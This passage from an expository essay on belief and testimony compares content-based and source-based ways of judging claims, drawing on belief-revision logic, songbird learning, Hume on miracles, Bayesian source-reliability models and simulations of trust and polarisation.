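Suppose someone looking for a flat in London finds an advert for "the last flat in the building" that goes on to mention two others. She can reject it because it contradicts itself, which is a test of *logical consistency*. Another advert makes sense but offers three bedrooms in the city centre for £200 a month, and she can reject it because of its poor *fit with her current beliefs* about rents. When she asks why the flat is so cheap, the landlord explains that he works abroad and cares more about finding a tidy tenant than about money. Now she has to judge the *quality of an argument*. Some learners also have an *innate template*, a standard they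 don't need to be taught. Young sparrows, for example, seem to have one for songs.

### Noticing a contradiction

Logical consistency is the most certain of these tests, because a message that contradicts itself is false whoever sends it. Sperber and colleagues point out that a few messages are even proved true by being said, such as a statement in French that the speaker can say a few words of French. But this test detects the fewest falsehoods, because most are consistent. A swindler with no flat to let, for example, can describe one at length without contradicting himself.

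The learner therefore has to compare the message with her other beliefs, and a thorough comparison would take far too long. Suppose her beliefs concern only 30 yes-or-no questions, with some beliefs linking one question to another. There are 2³⁰ possible combinations of answers, more than a billion, and she has to rule out every one to show that the message contradicts her beliefs taken together. Computer scientists know many shortcuts, but none that is quick in every case, and a real person has beliefs about far more than 30 questions.

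Sperber and colleagues argue that people avoid this problem by checking a message only against the few beliefs they need to understand it. Suppose a listener believes that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells her that he is only 22. To see why Lucy's remark is worth hearing, the listener recalls a few related beliefs, such as what Gil does for a living and how long doctors train, and works out what follows from them and the remark together. Since it takes many years to become a doctor, almost nobody can be one at 22, so either Gil isn't 22 or he isn't a doctor. Finding the conflict takes the listener little extra effort, because she had to recall those beliefs and draw those conclusions anyway.

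If she had found the conflict by using her own senses, she would simply have changed her mind. Someone who thinks Joan is in the garden, and then hears her talking in the living room, stops believing that she is in the garden. A conflict with something another person says can end in three ways:

- The listener doesn't trust the source, so she rejects the message. A drunk in the street tells her that there is a white elephant round the corner.
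- She trusts the source and isn't very sure of her own belief, so she corrects the belief. She had guessed from Gil's face that he was in his early twenties, and he tells her that he is 29.
- She is confident of both, so she has to choose. She had guessed that Gil was in his early twenties, and Lucy tells her that he must be in his early thirties.

The 22-year-old doctor is an example of the last case. The listener is too sure of how long medical training takes to change her mind about it, so she must either doubt Lucy or stop believing that Gil is a doctor. Sperber and colleagues expect people to make the smallest change that restores consistency. They think this usually takes a conscious decision unless one option is clearly better.

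In this account, the listener notices a conflict from the content but settles it partly by her opinion of the source. A listener with a purely content-based policy would have to settle every conflict by how sure she was of her own belief. If she were confident in her guess at Gil's age from his face, she would keep believing it even after Gil told her his age.

Children compare messages with their own knowledge from an early age. Sperber and colleagues cite research in which two-year-olds often contradicted and corrected statements they believed to be false. In other experiments, modelled on Solomon Asch's studies of conformity, several people in a row gave the same wrong answer about something a child could see, and most three-year-olds trusted their own eyes. These findings are good evidence that people make the comparison, but Sperber and colleagues infer that it takes almost no effort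 from their theory of how people understand speech.

If they are right, the check should be easy to evade, because it uses only the beliefs that come to mind. A flat hunter who is busy imagining her new commute may not recall what her friends pay in rent. A swindler can therefore steer the conversation away from beliefs that would expose a false claim. An honest speaker can also help the listener accept a true but surprising claim by reminding her of beliefs that support it.

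The check also fails on obscure claims, because a listener who doesn't quite know what a claim means can't clearly tell whether it contradicts what he believes. Sperber and colleagues give the example of the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who said that there was no such thing as a sexual relationship. Nearly everybody believes otherwise, so an admirer who took the claim literally would have to reject it and think less of Lacan. Instead, he assumes it means something deeper, leaves Lacan or his interpreters to say what, and accepts an idea he only half understands.

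### Revising only for credible claims

Belief revision, the branch of logic behind the example of the car owner and her mechanic, also has a formal version of the content test. *Credibility Limited Revision* (Hansson, Fermé and colleagues, 2001) lets the learner refuse some claims because of their content, whereas Booth and Hunter weaken a report according to its source.

Let K be the set of everything the learner believes, α the new claim, K ∗ α the result of accepting α in the ordinary way, and C the set of claims that she finds credible. Her new beliefs, written K ∘ α, are then:

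- K ∗ α, if α is in C
- K, if it is not.

The source appears nowhere in this definition, so it is a pure content policy.

The policy depends on how the learner fills C. In one method that Hansson and colleagues describe, the learner picks out some *core beliefs* and calls a claim credible if it doesn't contradict them. In another, the learner lists the situations to regard as credible and calls a claim credible if it is true in at least one of them. Hansson and colleagues prove that the two methods produce the same policies.

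For example, suppose the listener believes that Gil is a 29-year-old doctor. Her only core belief is that nobody is a doctor at 22. For simplicity, Gil can only be 22 or 29.

| Situation | Credible? |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Doctor, aged 29 | Yes (her present belief) |
| 2. Not a doctor, aged 29 | Yes |
| 3. Not a doctor, aged 22 | Yes |
| 4. Doctor, aged 22 | No |

Lucy says, "Gil is 22," which is true in situations 3 and 4. Situation 3 is credible, which makes the claim credible, so the listener accepts it. Situation 4 isn't credible, so the listener moves to situation 3 and stops believing that Gil is a doctor. If Lucy had instead said, "Gil is a 22-year-old doctor," which is true only in situation 4, the listener would have rejected the claim and gone on believing that he is a 29-year-old doctor.

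This happens because the listener accepts or rejects each message as a whole. In an example from Hansson and colleagues, somebody tells her that there is a living dinosaur in Australia, and also a living tree of a species that existed at the time of the dinosaurs. She has no opinion about the tree and would have believed in it if she had heard about it separately. But she finds the dinosaur incredible, so she rejects the whole message, including the part about the tree. Booth and Hunter's car owner avoids this loss by weakening her mechanic's report and keeping the part about the brakes.

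Because of this example, Hansson and colleagues also had to give up one of the standard theory's rules. Roughly, the rule is that if the tree is still possible after the learner has heard about the dinosaur, then hearing about both should make her believe in the tree. This makes sense if she believes in the dinosaur, but a learner who has rejected the dinosaur still regards the tree as possible, so the rule would make her believe in the tree because of a message she rejected. They therefore apply the rule only to claims that the learner accepts.

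They also discuss how the credibility of one claim affects that of others. If a claim is credible, its consequences should be too, since anyone who can believe that Gil is 22 can believe that he is under 30. But two credible claims needn't be credible together. The listener can believe that Gil is a doctor, and can believe that he is 22, but can't believe both at once.

Learners differ in what they find credible. Booth, Fermé and colleagues (2012), in *Credibility-Limited Revision Operators in Propositional Logic*, give the example of Agathe, who says she is having lunch with her father, and Bruno, who says he is having lunch with Queen Elizabeth II. The listener believes Agathe but not Bruno, because Bruno's claim is too far from what the listener already believes. A listener who knew that Bruno was the Queen's private secretary might have believed him. In their account, the set of credible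 situations therefore depends on the learner's beliefs and can change with them.

*Two level credibility-limited revisions* (Garapa, 2022) adds a middle level of credibility, between claims a learner believes and claims she ignores. When a claim at this level contradicts one of her beliefs, she gives up that belief but doesn't adopt the claim. If Bruno's friend had assumed that Bruno had never met the Queen, he might now keep an open mind about it.

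### Sparrows and honeybees

Some learners can judge information by its content before they have any relevant beliefs. A young songbird has to learn its song by listening to others, but it hears many species and should copy only its own. When researchers give young birds with no experience of song a choice of tape recordings, the birds copy the sounds of their own species.

Fledgling white-crowned sparrows can recognise their species' song without hearing all of it. Whaling, Solis and colleagues (1997), in *Acoustic and neural bases for innate recognition of song*, played recordings to fledglings that had never heard song and counted how often they called in response. The birds responded as strongly to a single phrase of their species' song, or to the song played backwards, as to the normal song, so their innate template for it seems to be rough.

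White-crowned sparrow songs always begin with a whistle. *A species-specific acoustic cue for selective song learning in the white-crowned sparrow* (2000) reports an experiment in which young birds heard altered songs on tape, and the results confirmed that the whistle helps them choose what to learn. Checking for the whistle is quick and needs no experience, but a bird that relied on it alone would accept any song that began with the right whistle.

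Tape recordings give an incomplete picture of how a sparrow chooses which songs to learn, because every song comes from the same loudspeaker. The bird can only go by content, just as a child who hears two names for a squeegee can only go by the informants. Peter Marler's experiments with tapes showed that white-crowned sparrows memorise songs between about 15 and 50 days of age. Nulty, Burt and colleagues note that this period seems to last longer when the tutor is a live bird, as Baptista and Petrinovich found. Young sparrows can even learn another species' song from a live tutor. One captive white-crowned sparrow learned the song of a strawberry finch it lived with, although it could hear plenty of its own species' song in the same aviary.

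A companion's influence can therefore sometimes outweigh the template. Fujii, Coulter and colleagues (2022) note in *Song Preference in Female and Juvenile Songbirds* that a young bird's preference for a tutor may depend on the adult's other behaviour and traits as well as its song, and that a preference influences what a bird does but doesn't determine it. Sparrows seem to have a policy based on both source and content, which may suit them well in the wild, where the adults that spend most time with a young sparrow are usually its parents.

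Honeybees once seemed to offer a more impressive example. A forager that finds food returns to the hive and performs a dance that indicates the food's direction and distance. James Gould trained foragers to feed from a boat in the middle of a lake. When they danced to indicate the boat's location, other bees seemed to ignore them, as if they knew that the spot was on water and that flowers don't grow there. If so, the bees would be rejecting a message as implausible after comparing it with a mental map, much as Lucy's listener does.

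When Wray and colleagues repeated the lake experiment in 2008, they did not confirm the original result, and concluded that bees do not reject dances for implausible places. Even the original result would have been weak evidence of disbelief, because a bee might accept the dance and still not want to fly over a lake.

### Dissonance, culture and counterintuitive science

Valiant gives three examples of content policies in human adults. One is *cognitive dissonance*, Leon Festinger's 1957 theory that people prefer their beliefs to be consistent with one another. Valiant takes this to mean that people resist a new belief that contradicts an old one.

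Much of the evidence for the theory comes from a different kind of experiment, in which researchers ask students to write an essay in favour of a policy they oppose. Some of the students feel free to refuse and others don't. In the classic studies, those who had felt free moved further towards the view in the essay, supposedly because they could not blame anyone else for it and so had to change their opinion to match. Vaidis and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024 with participants from laboratories in many countries, and found no significant difference between the students who had a choice and those who didn't. Students who had argued against their own view did end up closer to it than students who had written about something neutral, but they may have persuaded themselves while looking for arguments, which would explain the result without the classic theory.

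This casts doubt on a famous experiment, but it matters less for belief choice, because nobody in the experiment tells the students anything they could accept or reject. People can also resist claims that contradict their beliefs without feeling any discomfort. For example, Lucy's listener doubts that a doctor can be 22 because she has good evidence about medical training, and she would doubt it just as much if she had never met Gil.

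Discomfort would matter if it made people reject claims that they ought to find plausible. Suppose a man of average health takes two blood tests, and one result is surprisingly bad while the other is equally surprisingly good. If he compares the results only with what he already believes, he should doubt both equally. If he calls the laboratory about the bad result but celebrates the good one, he is still following a content-based policy, but a worse one, because he is judging the results by whether he wants them to be true.

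Valiant's next example is the *cultural cognition of risk*, a theory that people judge how dangerous something is according to their cultural beliefs. Two people could read the same report on nuclear power and reach opposite conclusions because one admires industry and the other distrusts it. This looks like a test of fit with current beliefs, but it can be hard to distinguish from a source policy. A reader may reject the claim that nuclear power is safe because it conflicts with his view of industry, or because it sounds like something his political opponents would say. In the second case, he is using the content as a clue to the source. If he would accept the same claim from his own side, he is following a source policy.

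The last example is science that conflicts with common sense. Valiant cites the psychologist Andrew Shtulman's suggestion that some people reject well-supported theories simply because they are counterintuitive. For example, the Earth seems to be still, and solid objects don't seem to be mostly empty space. Shtulman and a colleague found that such intuitions can survive even in people who have accepted the science. Adults took longer to judge statements on which science and intuition disagree, such as "the Earth goes round the Sun", than statements on which they agree, such as "the Moon goes round the Earth". A slow answer isn't a rejection, but if an old intuition can still interfere after years of schooling, it is likely to be a bigger obstacle for somebody hearing the theory for the first time.

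Yet most people in rich countries believe that the Earth goes round the Sun. Hardly any of them have checked, so they must have let a source overrule their intuitions. Valiant adds that people, even children, have sophisticated ways of taking account of evidence that contradicts their beliefs.

### Locking in early mistakes

A learner who judges messages by her present beliefs will judge them badly if those beliefs are wrong. Suppose a child first hears that whales are fish, believes it, and then accepts only messages that fit that belief. She rejects "whales breathe air" and "whales feed their young on milk", either of which could have corrected her, and accepts "whales lay eggs", which is also false. A second child follows the same policy but judges all three messages correctly, only because she happened to hear first that whales are mammals.

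In credibility-limited revision, a false core belief is permanent. Rejecting a claim changes neither the learner's beliefs nor her set of core beliefs. She will therefore treat the thousandth report of a dinosaur as she treated the first, even if the reports come from a thousand zoologists who have never met.

How much a learner loses by rejecting surprising claims depends on how many of her beliefs are right. Suppose she hears 100 claims, each of which contradicts a different one of her beliefs. If 95 of those beliefs are right, rejecting all the claims saves her from 95 mistakes but makes her miss 5 truths. If only 40 are right, she avoids 40 mistakes and misses 60 truths. If other people know anything, they will also contradict her more often when she is wrong than when she is right, so a belief they keep contradicting is probably less reliable than her average one.

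A better reply is that a content test can be more flexible. The learner can keep her core beliefs to a minimum, or have none and treat prior plausibility as a matter of degree, so that she can still accept a surprising claim but needs more evidence for it than for an ordinary one. Sometimes she can also check the claim directly.

The learner can also reach a surprising truth in stages. Booth and colleagues let the set of credible situations change with her beliefs, so a claim she would reject today can become credible after she accepts another one. Lucy's listener won't believe that Gil is a doctor at 22. But if Lucy first tells her that Gil was a prodigy who started university at 13, she may accept that, since prodigies exist, and then his being a doctor at 22 no longer seems absurd. Good teachers often use this method, and so do confidence tricksters, who gain their victims' belief in stages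 before asking for money.

### Clever arguments

When a speaker expects a listener to reject a claim, she can offer an argument for it. If the listener accepts the premises and sees that the conclusion follows, rejecting it would be inconsistent, so the check for consistency that worked against her claim now supports it.

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, whose work Sperber and colleagues summarise, think that reasoning is mainly for producing arguments that will convince others and judging the arguments that others produce. They cite the *confirmation bias*, the strong tendency to look for reasons in favour of what one already thinks. One would expect this bias in a tool for persuasion, though it would be a strange defect in a tool meant only for finding the truth. It may even be efficient when people disagree and want to get the right answer, because each of them finds the arguments for one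 side and checks the arguments for the other. When everyone in a group agrees, nobody checks the arguments, and the members can become overconfident or more extreme.

Someone reading a persuasive book alone has nobody to argue the other side, and reading the other side's books may not be enough. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, describes trying this in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory that rewrites the chronology of the ancient world, and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them so obviously correct that he felt stupid for having believed Velikovsky. He changed his mind again after reading the replies to the rebuttals, and this went on for several more rounds.

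Reading other cranks finally stopped Alexander. Several had evidence that seemed overwhelming, but their theories couldn't all be true. Noah's Flood can't have been a memory of both the sinking of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones about ancient history, so he should ignore them and believe the professors of archaeology. He calls this policy epistemic learned helplessness. If somebody gives him a brilliant argument that the Early Bronze Age was nothing like what the textbooks describe, he will agree that it sounds convincing but refuse to change his mind.

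He justifies this by pointing out that if false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, then "argument convincingness provides no evidence either way". An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the reader's skill. Suppose there are 2,000 unorthodox theories about the ancient world, 100 of them true, and every true theory comes with an argument the reader finds convincing.

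| False theories the reader sees through | False theories that convince the reader | Chance that a convincing theory is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,900 | 5% |
| Half | 950 | About 10% |
| Nine in ten | 190 | About 34% |
| Ninety-nine in a hundred | 19 | About 84% |

A reader who sees through none of the false theories learns nothing from being convinced, because a theory that convinces him is still only 5 percent likely to be true. Even a reader who sees through nine in ten should usually disbelieve a theory that convinces him. Believing what he finds convincing is reasonable only in the last row. This is presumably why experts can reasonably follow arguments in their own field.

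Alexander doesn't recommend ignoring every convincing argument, which would include his own essay. He says that he trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, but makes an exception for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. His experience with the cranks suggests a way to identify those fields. If someone reads five theories that contradict one another and finds each convincing, at least four false theories must have convinced him. He can work this out without knowing which theory, if any, is true.

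A more serious objection is that some unorthodox theories are right. People who ignore all arguments for strange conclusions will keep whatever beliefs they grew up with, and Alexander admits that in some circles the strange conclusion is that astrology doesn't work. He also concedes that only people who never learn to ignore arguments can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong. He thinks they are also more likely to become terrorists or believe in homeopathy, and he is glad that most people are more cautious.

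That seems right as a division of labour, provided that enough people follow arguments and the rest eventually listen to them. Alexander describes medicine as working roughly like this. He quotes an estimate that between 50 and 90 percent of medical studies are wrong, so a sensible doctor ignores an exciting new study, however plausible, and waits for the organisations that review such studies to say what she should learn from them. Because she now relies on a source instead of judging the content herself, she will repeat the organisation's mistakes, even when a patient brings her a good argument against them.

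## How evidence about the source and the content combine

A doctor who waits for the official review is judging by the source, while a flat hunter who ignores an advert for a £200 flat is judging by the content. Each leaves out evidence that the other would use. Bayes' theorem combines both kinds of evidence, and it also gives how much a claim should change the listener's opinion of whoever made it.

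### A guide who may be bluffing

The standard version comes from *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, set out its two main assumptions, that a reliable source always reports the truth and that an unreliable source answers at random. The listener doesn't know which kind she is dealing with.

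Suppose a visitor to a nature reserve points at a distant duck and asks a guide whether it belongs to a certain rare species. He says yes. What she should believe now depends on three numbers:

- p, the prior plausibility of the claim
- r, the probability that the guide is reliable
- a, the probability that an unreliable guide would say yes, whatever the duck is.

The guide can come to say yes in two ways. He may be reliable and the duck rare, which has probability pr, assuming that his reliability has nothing to do with which duck is on the lake. Or he may be bluffing and happen to say yes, which has probability (1 − r)a. The total probability of a yes is therefore pr + (1 − r)a. The duck is rare in every case of the first kind and in a fraction p of the second. Dividing by the total gives

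- probability that the claim is true = p(r + (1 − r)a) / (pr + (1 − r)a)
- probability that the guide is reliable = pr / (pr + (1 − r)a).

The visitor starts with a good opinion of the guide, so r = 0.9, and she thinks a bluffer would say yes half the time, so a = 0.5. The table shows what she should believe if he says the duck is rare, as 1 in 100 ducks are, or female, as half are.

| The guide says | Claim, before | Claim, after | Guide reliable, before | Guide reliable, after |
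| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "It's a female" | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| "It's the rare species" | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.15 |

Counting cases confirms the second row, where her trust in the guide drops sharply. Imagine 2,000 visitors who each ask a guide whether the duck they are looking at is the rare species. Twenty of them are looking at a rare duck. Of those, 18 have a reliable guide, who says yes, and 2 have a bluffer, one of whom says yes. The other 1,980 are looking at a common duck. Of those, 1,782 have a reliable guide, who says no, and 198 have a bluffer, 99 of whom say yes. Altogether, 118 visitors hear a yes, but only 19 of them are looking at a rare duck and 18 have a reliable guide.

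The visitor's opinion of the guide falls because a bluffer is more likely than an expert to report a rare duck. In general, her opinion of him changes by a factor of p / (pr + (1 − r)a). The denominator is a weighted average of p and a, so it lies between them. Her opinion therefore rises when p is greater than a, falls when p is smaller, and stays the same when they are equal, as they were for the female duck.

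An improbable claim doesn't always count against the speaker, because a may be tiny too. Suppose the guide looks through his telescope and reads the number 4817 off a ring on the duck's leg. The prior plausibility of that number is 1 in 10,000, far lower than that of the rare species. But a bluffer inventing a number would also have picked 4817 only about once in 10,000 times. Because p equals a, the visitor should think no worse of the guide and should give the number a probability of 0.9. For the same reason, people are right to believe a newspaper's report of the winning lottery numbers.

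The value of a can also represent a source's motive to mislead. Suppose Joan knows about Japanese prints but may be less than honest when she is selling one. There is an even chance that she is reliable today and an even chance that the print is an original. If she is unreliable, she will certainly call it an original, so a is 1 for the report "original" and 0 for "copy". Hearing "original" should raise the buyer's probability that the print is an original from a half to two thirds, while hearing "copy" should make the buyer certain that it is a copy.

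### What each pure policy leaves out

In odds, the rule becomes a multiplication. The new odds on the claim are the old odds times

1 + r / ((1 − r)a).

With the visitor's figures, the multiplier is 19. The old odds come from the content, and the multiplier comes mostly from the source, although *a* can depend on both. A pure content policy ignores the multiplier, while a pure source policy applies it to the same starting odds every time, as if all claims were equally plausible beforehand. The table adds a second guide, whom the visitor trusts much less (*r* = 0.2, which gives a multiplier of 1.5).

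| Claim | Pure content | Pure source, trusted guide | Both, trusted guide | Both, doubtful guide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Female | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| Rare species | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.015 |

The pure source policy assumes even odds, which happens to give the right answer for the female duck but a badly wrong one for the rare duck. The pure content policy gives no weight to what the guides say, however many of them agree.

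Whether 0.16 is enough to justify a long walk round the lake depends on how bad a wasted walk would be. The rule also requires a value for r but gives a learner no way to find one.

### Hume and the independent witnesses

The Scottish philosopher David Hume made much the same comparison in his essay on miracles, published in 1748. He argued that experience supports the laws of nature as uniformly as it supports anything, so a breach of them is about as improbable as an event can be, while witnesses are often mistaken or dishonest. He concluded that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event.

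In the model, a claim that somebody has asserted is more likely true than false only if a true report was more likely than a false one. The claim about the rare duck fails this test, since 19 visitors heard a true yes and 99 heard a false one.

The main reply to Hume is that there may be more than one witness. Suppose the visitor asks a second guide, equally trusted, who is watching from another hide and hasn't spoken to the first. If he also says yes, the odds rise by another factor of 19, from 19:99 to 361:99, and the probability of a rare duck reaches 0.78. The probability that the first guide is reliable, which had dropped to 0.15, recovers to 0.74. If a third guide agrees, the probability of a rare duck rises to nearly 0.99.

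Enough supporting reports can make any claim with a prior above zero more likely than not, because each report multiplies the odds by a number greater than 1. Five trusted guides, or 35 doubtful ones, are enough for a one-in-a-million claim. A prior of exactly zero is a poor starting point because no evidence can raise it. Somebody who gave miracles a prior of zero could not believe in one even after watching it happen.

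The reply needs the witnesses to be independent, meaning that if the claim is false, one witness's mistake makes another's no more likely. Five guides who have all read the same wrong notice in the car park provide little more evidence than one. Even a small chance of a shared mistake limits how much adding witnesses can help. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that every guide would say yes when the bird was a common duck, because of a notice, a hoax or a trick of the light. Then no number of guides can multiply the odds by more than 1,000, and a one-in-a-million claim will stay below about one in a thousand. Hume's critics are therefore right about the arithmetic, but his test still applies to the witnesses as a group, who pass it only if it is less likely that they all went wrong at once than that the event happened.

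Asking the same guide twice helps less than asking two guides. If a bluffer picks his answer at random each time, he will often contradict himself, so a repeated yes is some evidence that the guide isn't bluffing. It raises the probability of the rare duck from 0.16 to 0.27. If a bluffer would stick to his first answer, a repeated yes adds no evidence.

### Whether people think less of someone who says something unlikely

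In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) tested whether people judge a claim differently after learning its source, and whether they judge a source differently after reading its claim. In one experiment, 99 people rated how convincing a claim was, from 0 to 10, and rated it again after learning who had made it. One claim was that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough. The source was Michael, described as either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Other participants saw a less surprising version that recommended drinking plenty of fluids. In a companion experiment, 131 people rated how reliable the source was before and after reading his claim.

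Collins and colleagues recruited most of these participants through mailing lists at Lund University in Sweden. They then repeated both experiments on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, with 79 people in each. The table shows the estimated average change in rating.

| What changed | Lund | Mechanical Turk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in the claim, given a reliable source | +1.84 | +2.23 |
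| Belief in the claim, given an unreliable source | −0.72 | −1.73 |
| View of the source, after an expected claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| View of the source, after an unexpected claim | −1.12 | −0.20 |

Participants in both samples thought better of someone who said something expected. Those in the Lund sample also thought clearly worse of someone who said something unexpected. In the Mechanical Turk sample, the drop in opinion was small, with a plausible range of −0.64 to +0.22, so the replication neither confirmed the effect nor ruled it out.

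A third experiment, with 416 people, did not mention reliability. Participants read two claims from one source and rated only the second. In one pair, Michael the nurse tells someone that valium is good for a cough, and later says that a new medicine called Fluentem can prevent heart attacks and strokes. People rated the second claim 0.64 points higher on average when the first was expected than when it was unexpected. Another group saw only the second claim, and their ratings were much closer to those of people who had first read an expected claim. This suggests that unexpected claims lower a source's credibility more than expected claims raise it, although Collins and colleagues did not find a clear difference between this group and either of the others.

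The model predicts the same pattern. After the guide announces a rare duck, the visitor's probability that he is reliable drops to 0.15. If he then says that another duck is female, she should give that claim a probability of only 0.58, rather than the 0.95 she would have given it before the announcement.

These results fit poorly with the Elaboration Likelihood Model, an influential theory of persuasion. In its classic form, people weigh the arguments if they care about the topic and otherwise go by who is speaking. Later versions let the two interact, but participants in these experiments had no personal stake in anyone's cough, so according to the theory they should have relied on simple cues about the speaker. Instead, they seem to have judged the speaker by what he said, and then used that judgment to evaluate the next thing he said.

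People also believed a claim less after learning that it came from an unreliable source. This should never happen in Bovens and Hartmann's model, because the least reliable source in it answers at random, and a random answer is no evidence either way. Collins and colleagues take the result as a sign that people treat some sources as worse than random, so that an assertion from them is evidence of the opposite, as a buyer might treat a used-car dealer's advice on which car is better. A simpler possibility is that participants, who gave their first rating without being told the source, imagined an ordinary person making the claim. Learning that the source was a drug addict would then remove some support without adding any evidence against the claim.

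In a different kind of task, people failed to ignore a source that really was random. In *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, participants chose repeatedly between options and received feedback on their choices from agents of varying credibility. They were more likely to repeat a choice after praise from an agent they knew lied half the time. That feedback carried no information, and using it made them less accurate.

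### Trusting people who agree with you

Participants in Collins and colleagues' experiments marked a source down for making claims they found unlikely, although none of the claims had turned out to be false. Nor did participants think the claims were certainly false, since their first ratings averaged about 3 out of 10 at Lund and about 4 on Mechanical Turk. People can mark a source down in this way for almost any statement, whereas proven errors are fairly rare. Collins and colleagues point out that this reaction could therefore do a great deal to drive opposing groups apart.

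A model by the philosopher Erik Olsson shows how. In this model a source can be anything from always right to always wrong, and the listener gives each possible reliability x a probability. Her *trust*, m, is the average. When the source asserts a claim to which she gives probability p, she makes two changes:

- She multiplies the odds on the claim by m / (1 − m).
- She multiplies the probability of each x by xp + (1 − x)(1 − p), the chance that a source of that reliability would have said this, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one.

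If m is above a half, an assertion counts in favour of the claim. If m is below a half, it counts against.

As an example, one reader of a local newspaper supports a planned bypass and another opposes it. Both start with a trust of about two thirds in the newspaper. It then publishes four articles, each concluding that the bypass would cut traffic. Applying Olsson's rules after each article gives these figures for each reader's belief in the claim and trust in the newspaper.

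| Articles read | Supporter's belief | Supporter's trust | Opponent's belief | Opponent's trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

At first, the opponent trusts the newspaper enough that his belief doubles. But each article also lowers his trust in the newspaper, and after the second his trust is below a half. From then on, every article in favour of the bypass makes him more doubtful about it. By the end, before the bypass has been built or any traffic counted, the two readers disagree more than when they started, although they read the same articles, began with the same trust and followed the same rule.

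### Expectations and outcomes

The two readers judge a source by how well its claims fit what they already think, which is called *updating on expectations*. The alternative, *updating on outcomes*, is to wait and see whether the source was right. The makers of a pregnancy test update on outcomes when they give it to many women and later compare the results with who had a baby.

Both kinds of updating fit the same formula. A learner who finds out the answer can replace p with 1 or 0. If a warden catches the duck and it is the rare species, p becomes 1, and the probability that the guide is reliable rises from 0.15 to 0.95. If it is a common species, both p and the probability that the guide is reliable fall to 0. The five-year-olds who stopped trusting a teacher for calling a brush a plate were close to this position, because they could recognize a brush. When p is between 0 and 1, the learner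 updates on expectations instead.

Outcomes are better evidence, but a learner often can't get them. In *Knowledge through social networks*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) note that outcome-based estimates need an event that happens repeatedly and that somebody can observe. Oswald's alleged murder of Kennedy doesn't meet these conditions, and a jury may hear a witness speak about only one case. The two methods are also not fully distinct. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) observe that nobody sees a pregnancy directly. People see a bump and later a baby, and interpret them using background beliefs. An outcome is then a claim whose p is so close to 1 or 0 that it isn't worth arguing about.

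### Simulated learners

In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) simulated how well a learner does by updating on expectations. The learner follows Olsson's rules and receives ten reports from one source about one claim. Its trust in the source starts at two thirds, while a rival learner's trust stays at 0.66 whatever the source says. The source's true reliability and the base rate (the probability that the claim is true in any given run) each range from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, giving 441 combinations with 1,000 runs of each. The score is the squared difference between the learner's final belief and the truth.

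The learner that never updated its trust in the source did about as well as the one that did, and was slightly more accurate when the source was right more often than not. Merdes and colleagues added a learner that applies Bovens and Hartmann's formula after each report, and its results were almost identical to those of the Olsson learner.

All the learners failed against a liar. With trust fixed at 0.66, each report nearly doubles the odds, so after ten lies in a row the learner gives a falsehood a probability of more than 99.8 percent. The Olsson learner can in principle discover that a source always lies, since its range of possible reliabilities goes down to 0. But if it starts at even odds on the claim, three lies raise the probability it gives the falsehood to 90 percent and its trust in the liar from 0.67 to 0.75, because it can compare the reports only with a belief that came from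 the same liar. Starting with a trust of exactly 0.5 does not help, because a learner at even odds on both the claim and the source never learns anything.

The learners did better when they were given the base rate as their prior. The Olsson learner's trust then came close to the source's true reliability if the base rate was near 0 or 1, and it handled lying sources noticeably better than the other learners, though still often badly. But Merdes and colleagues found that estimating the source's reliability well improved accuracy about the claim surprisingly little. With a very reliable source and an extreme base rate, the Olsson learner did worse than the fixed-trust learner, and worse than it had without the base rate. Its prior was so strong that the reports barely changed its belief in the claim, and it lowered its trust in the source when true reports were surprising.

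Olsson designed his model for groups, in a simulation called Laputa. Hahn and colleagues rebuilt it in 2024 with populations of 30, 60 or 90 learners, linked like real acquaintances in clusters of neighbours joined by a few long-range ties. All start undecided about a single claim. At each of 50 steps, a learner has a 1 in 10 chance of receiving evidence from the world, and this evidence is correct 55, 66 or 75 percent of the time. Once a learner is more than 80 percent confident that the claim is true or that it is false, it has a 1 in 4 chance of telling its neighbours. Each learner also has a "shadow" that gets the same evidence from the world but never communicates, which isolates the effect of communication.

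Again, updating trust made little difference to accuracy, and talking improved it only sometimes. But both increased polarisation, even though the learners had no loyalties and no goal other than accuracy. Hahn and colleagues count a population as polarised if it contains at least one learner more than 99.9 percent sure that the claim is true and at least one equally sure that it is false. Shadows, which don't talk to each other, never polarised when their trust was fixed, but sometimes did when they updated it on expectations. Talking made polarisation more common for both kinds of learner. Talking and updating together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, and this combined effect grew with the size of the network.

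Von Sydow and colleagues followed such networks over time, running each setting 100 times with 50 learners and a claim that was always true. Learners that talked and updated their trust were ahead early on, because a group that is mostly right gets more confident in itself and converges faster. When the evidence was right 66 percent of the time, fixed-trust learners who talked later overtook them, because some of the updating groups had split into stable camps that each treated the other's reports as evidence for their own side. Isolated learners with fixed trust were the slowest, since each could expect only about five pieces of evidence in 50 steps. Given enough time, though, they would beat all the others, because they cannot get trapped in a loop and independent evidence that is mostly right must eventually convince them.

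### The reply that the priors may be sound

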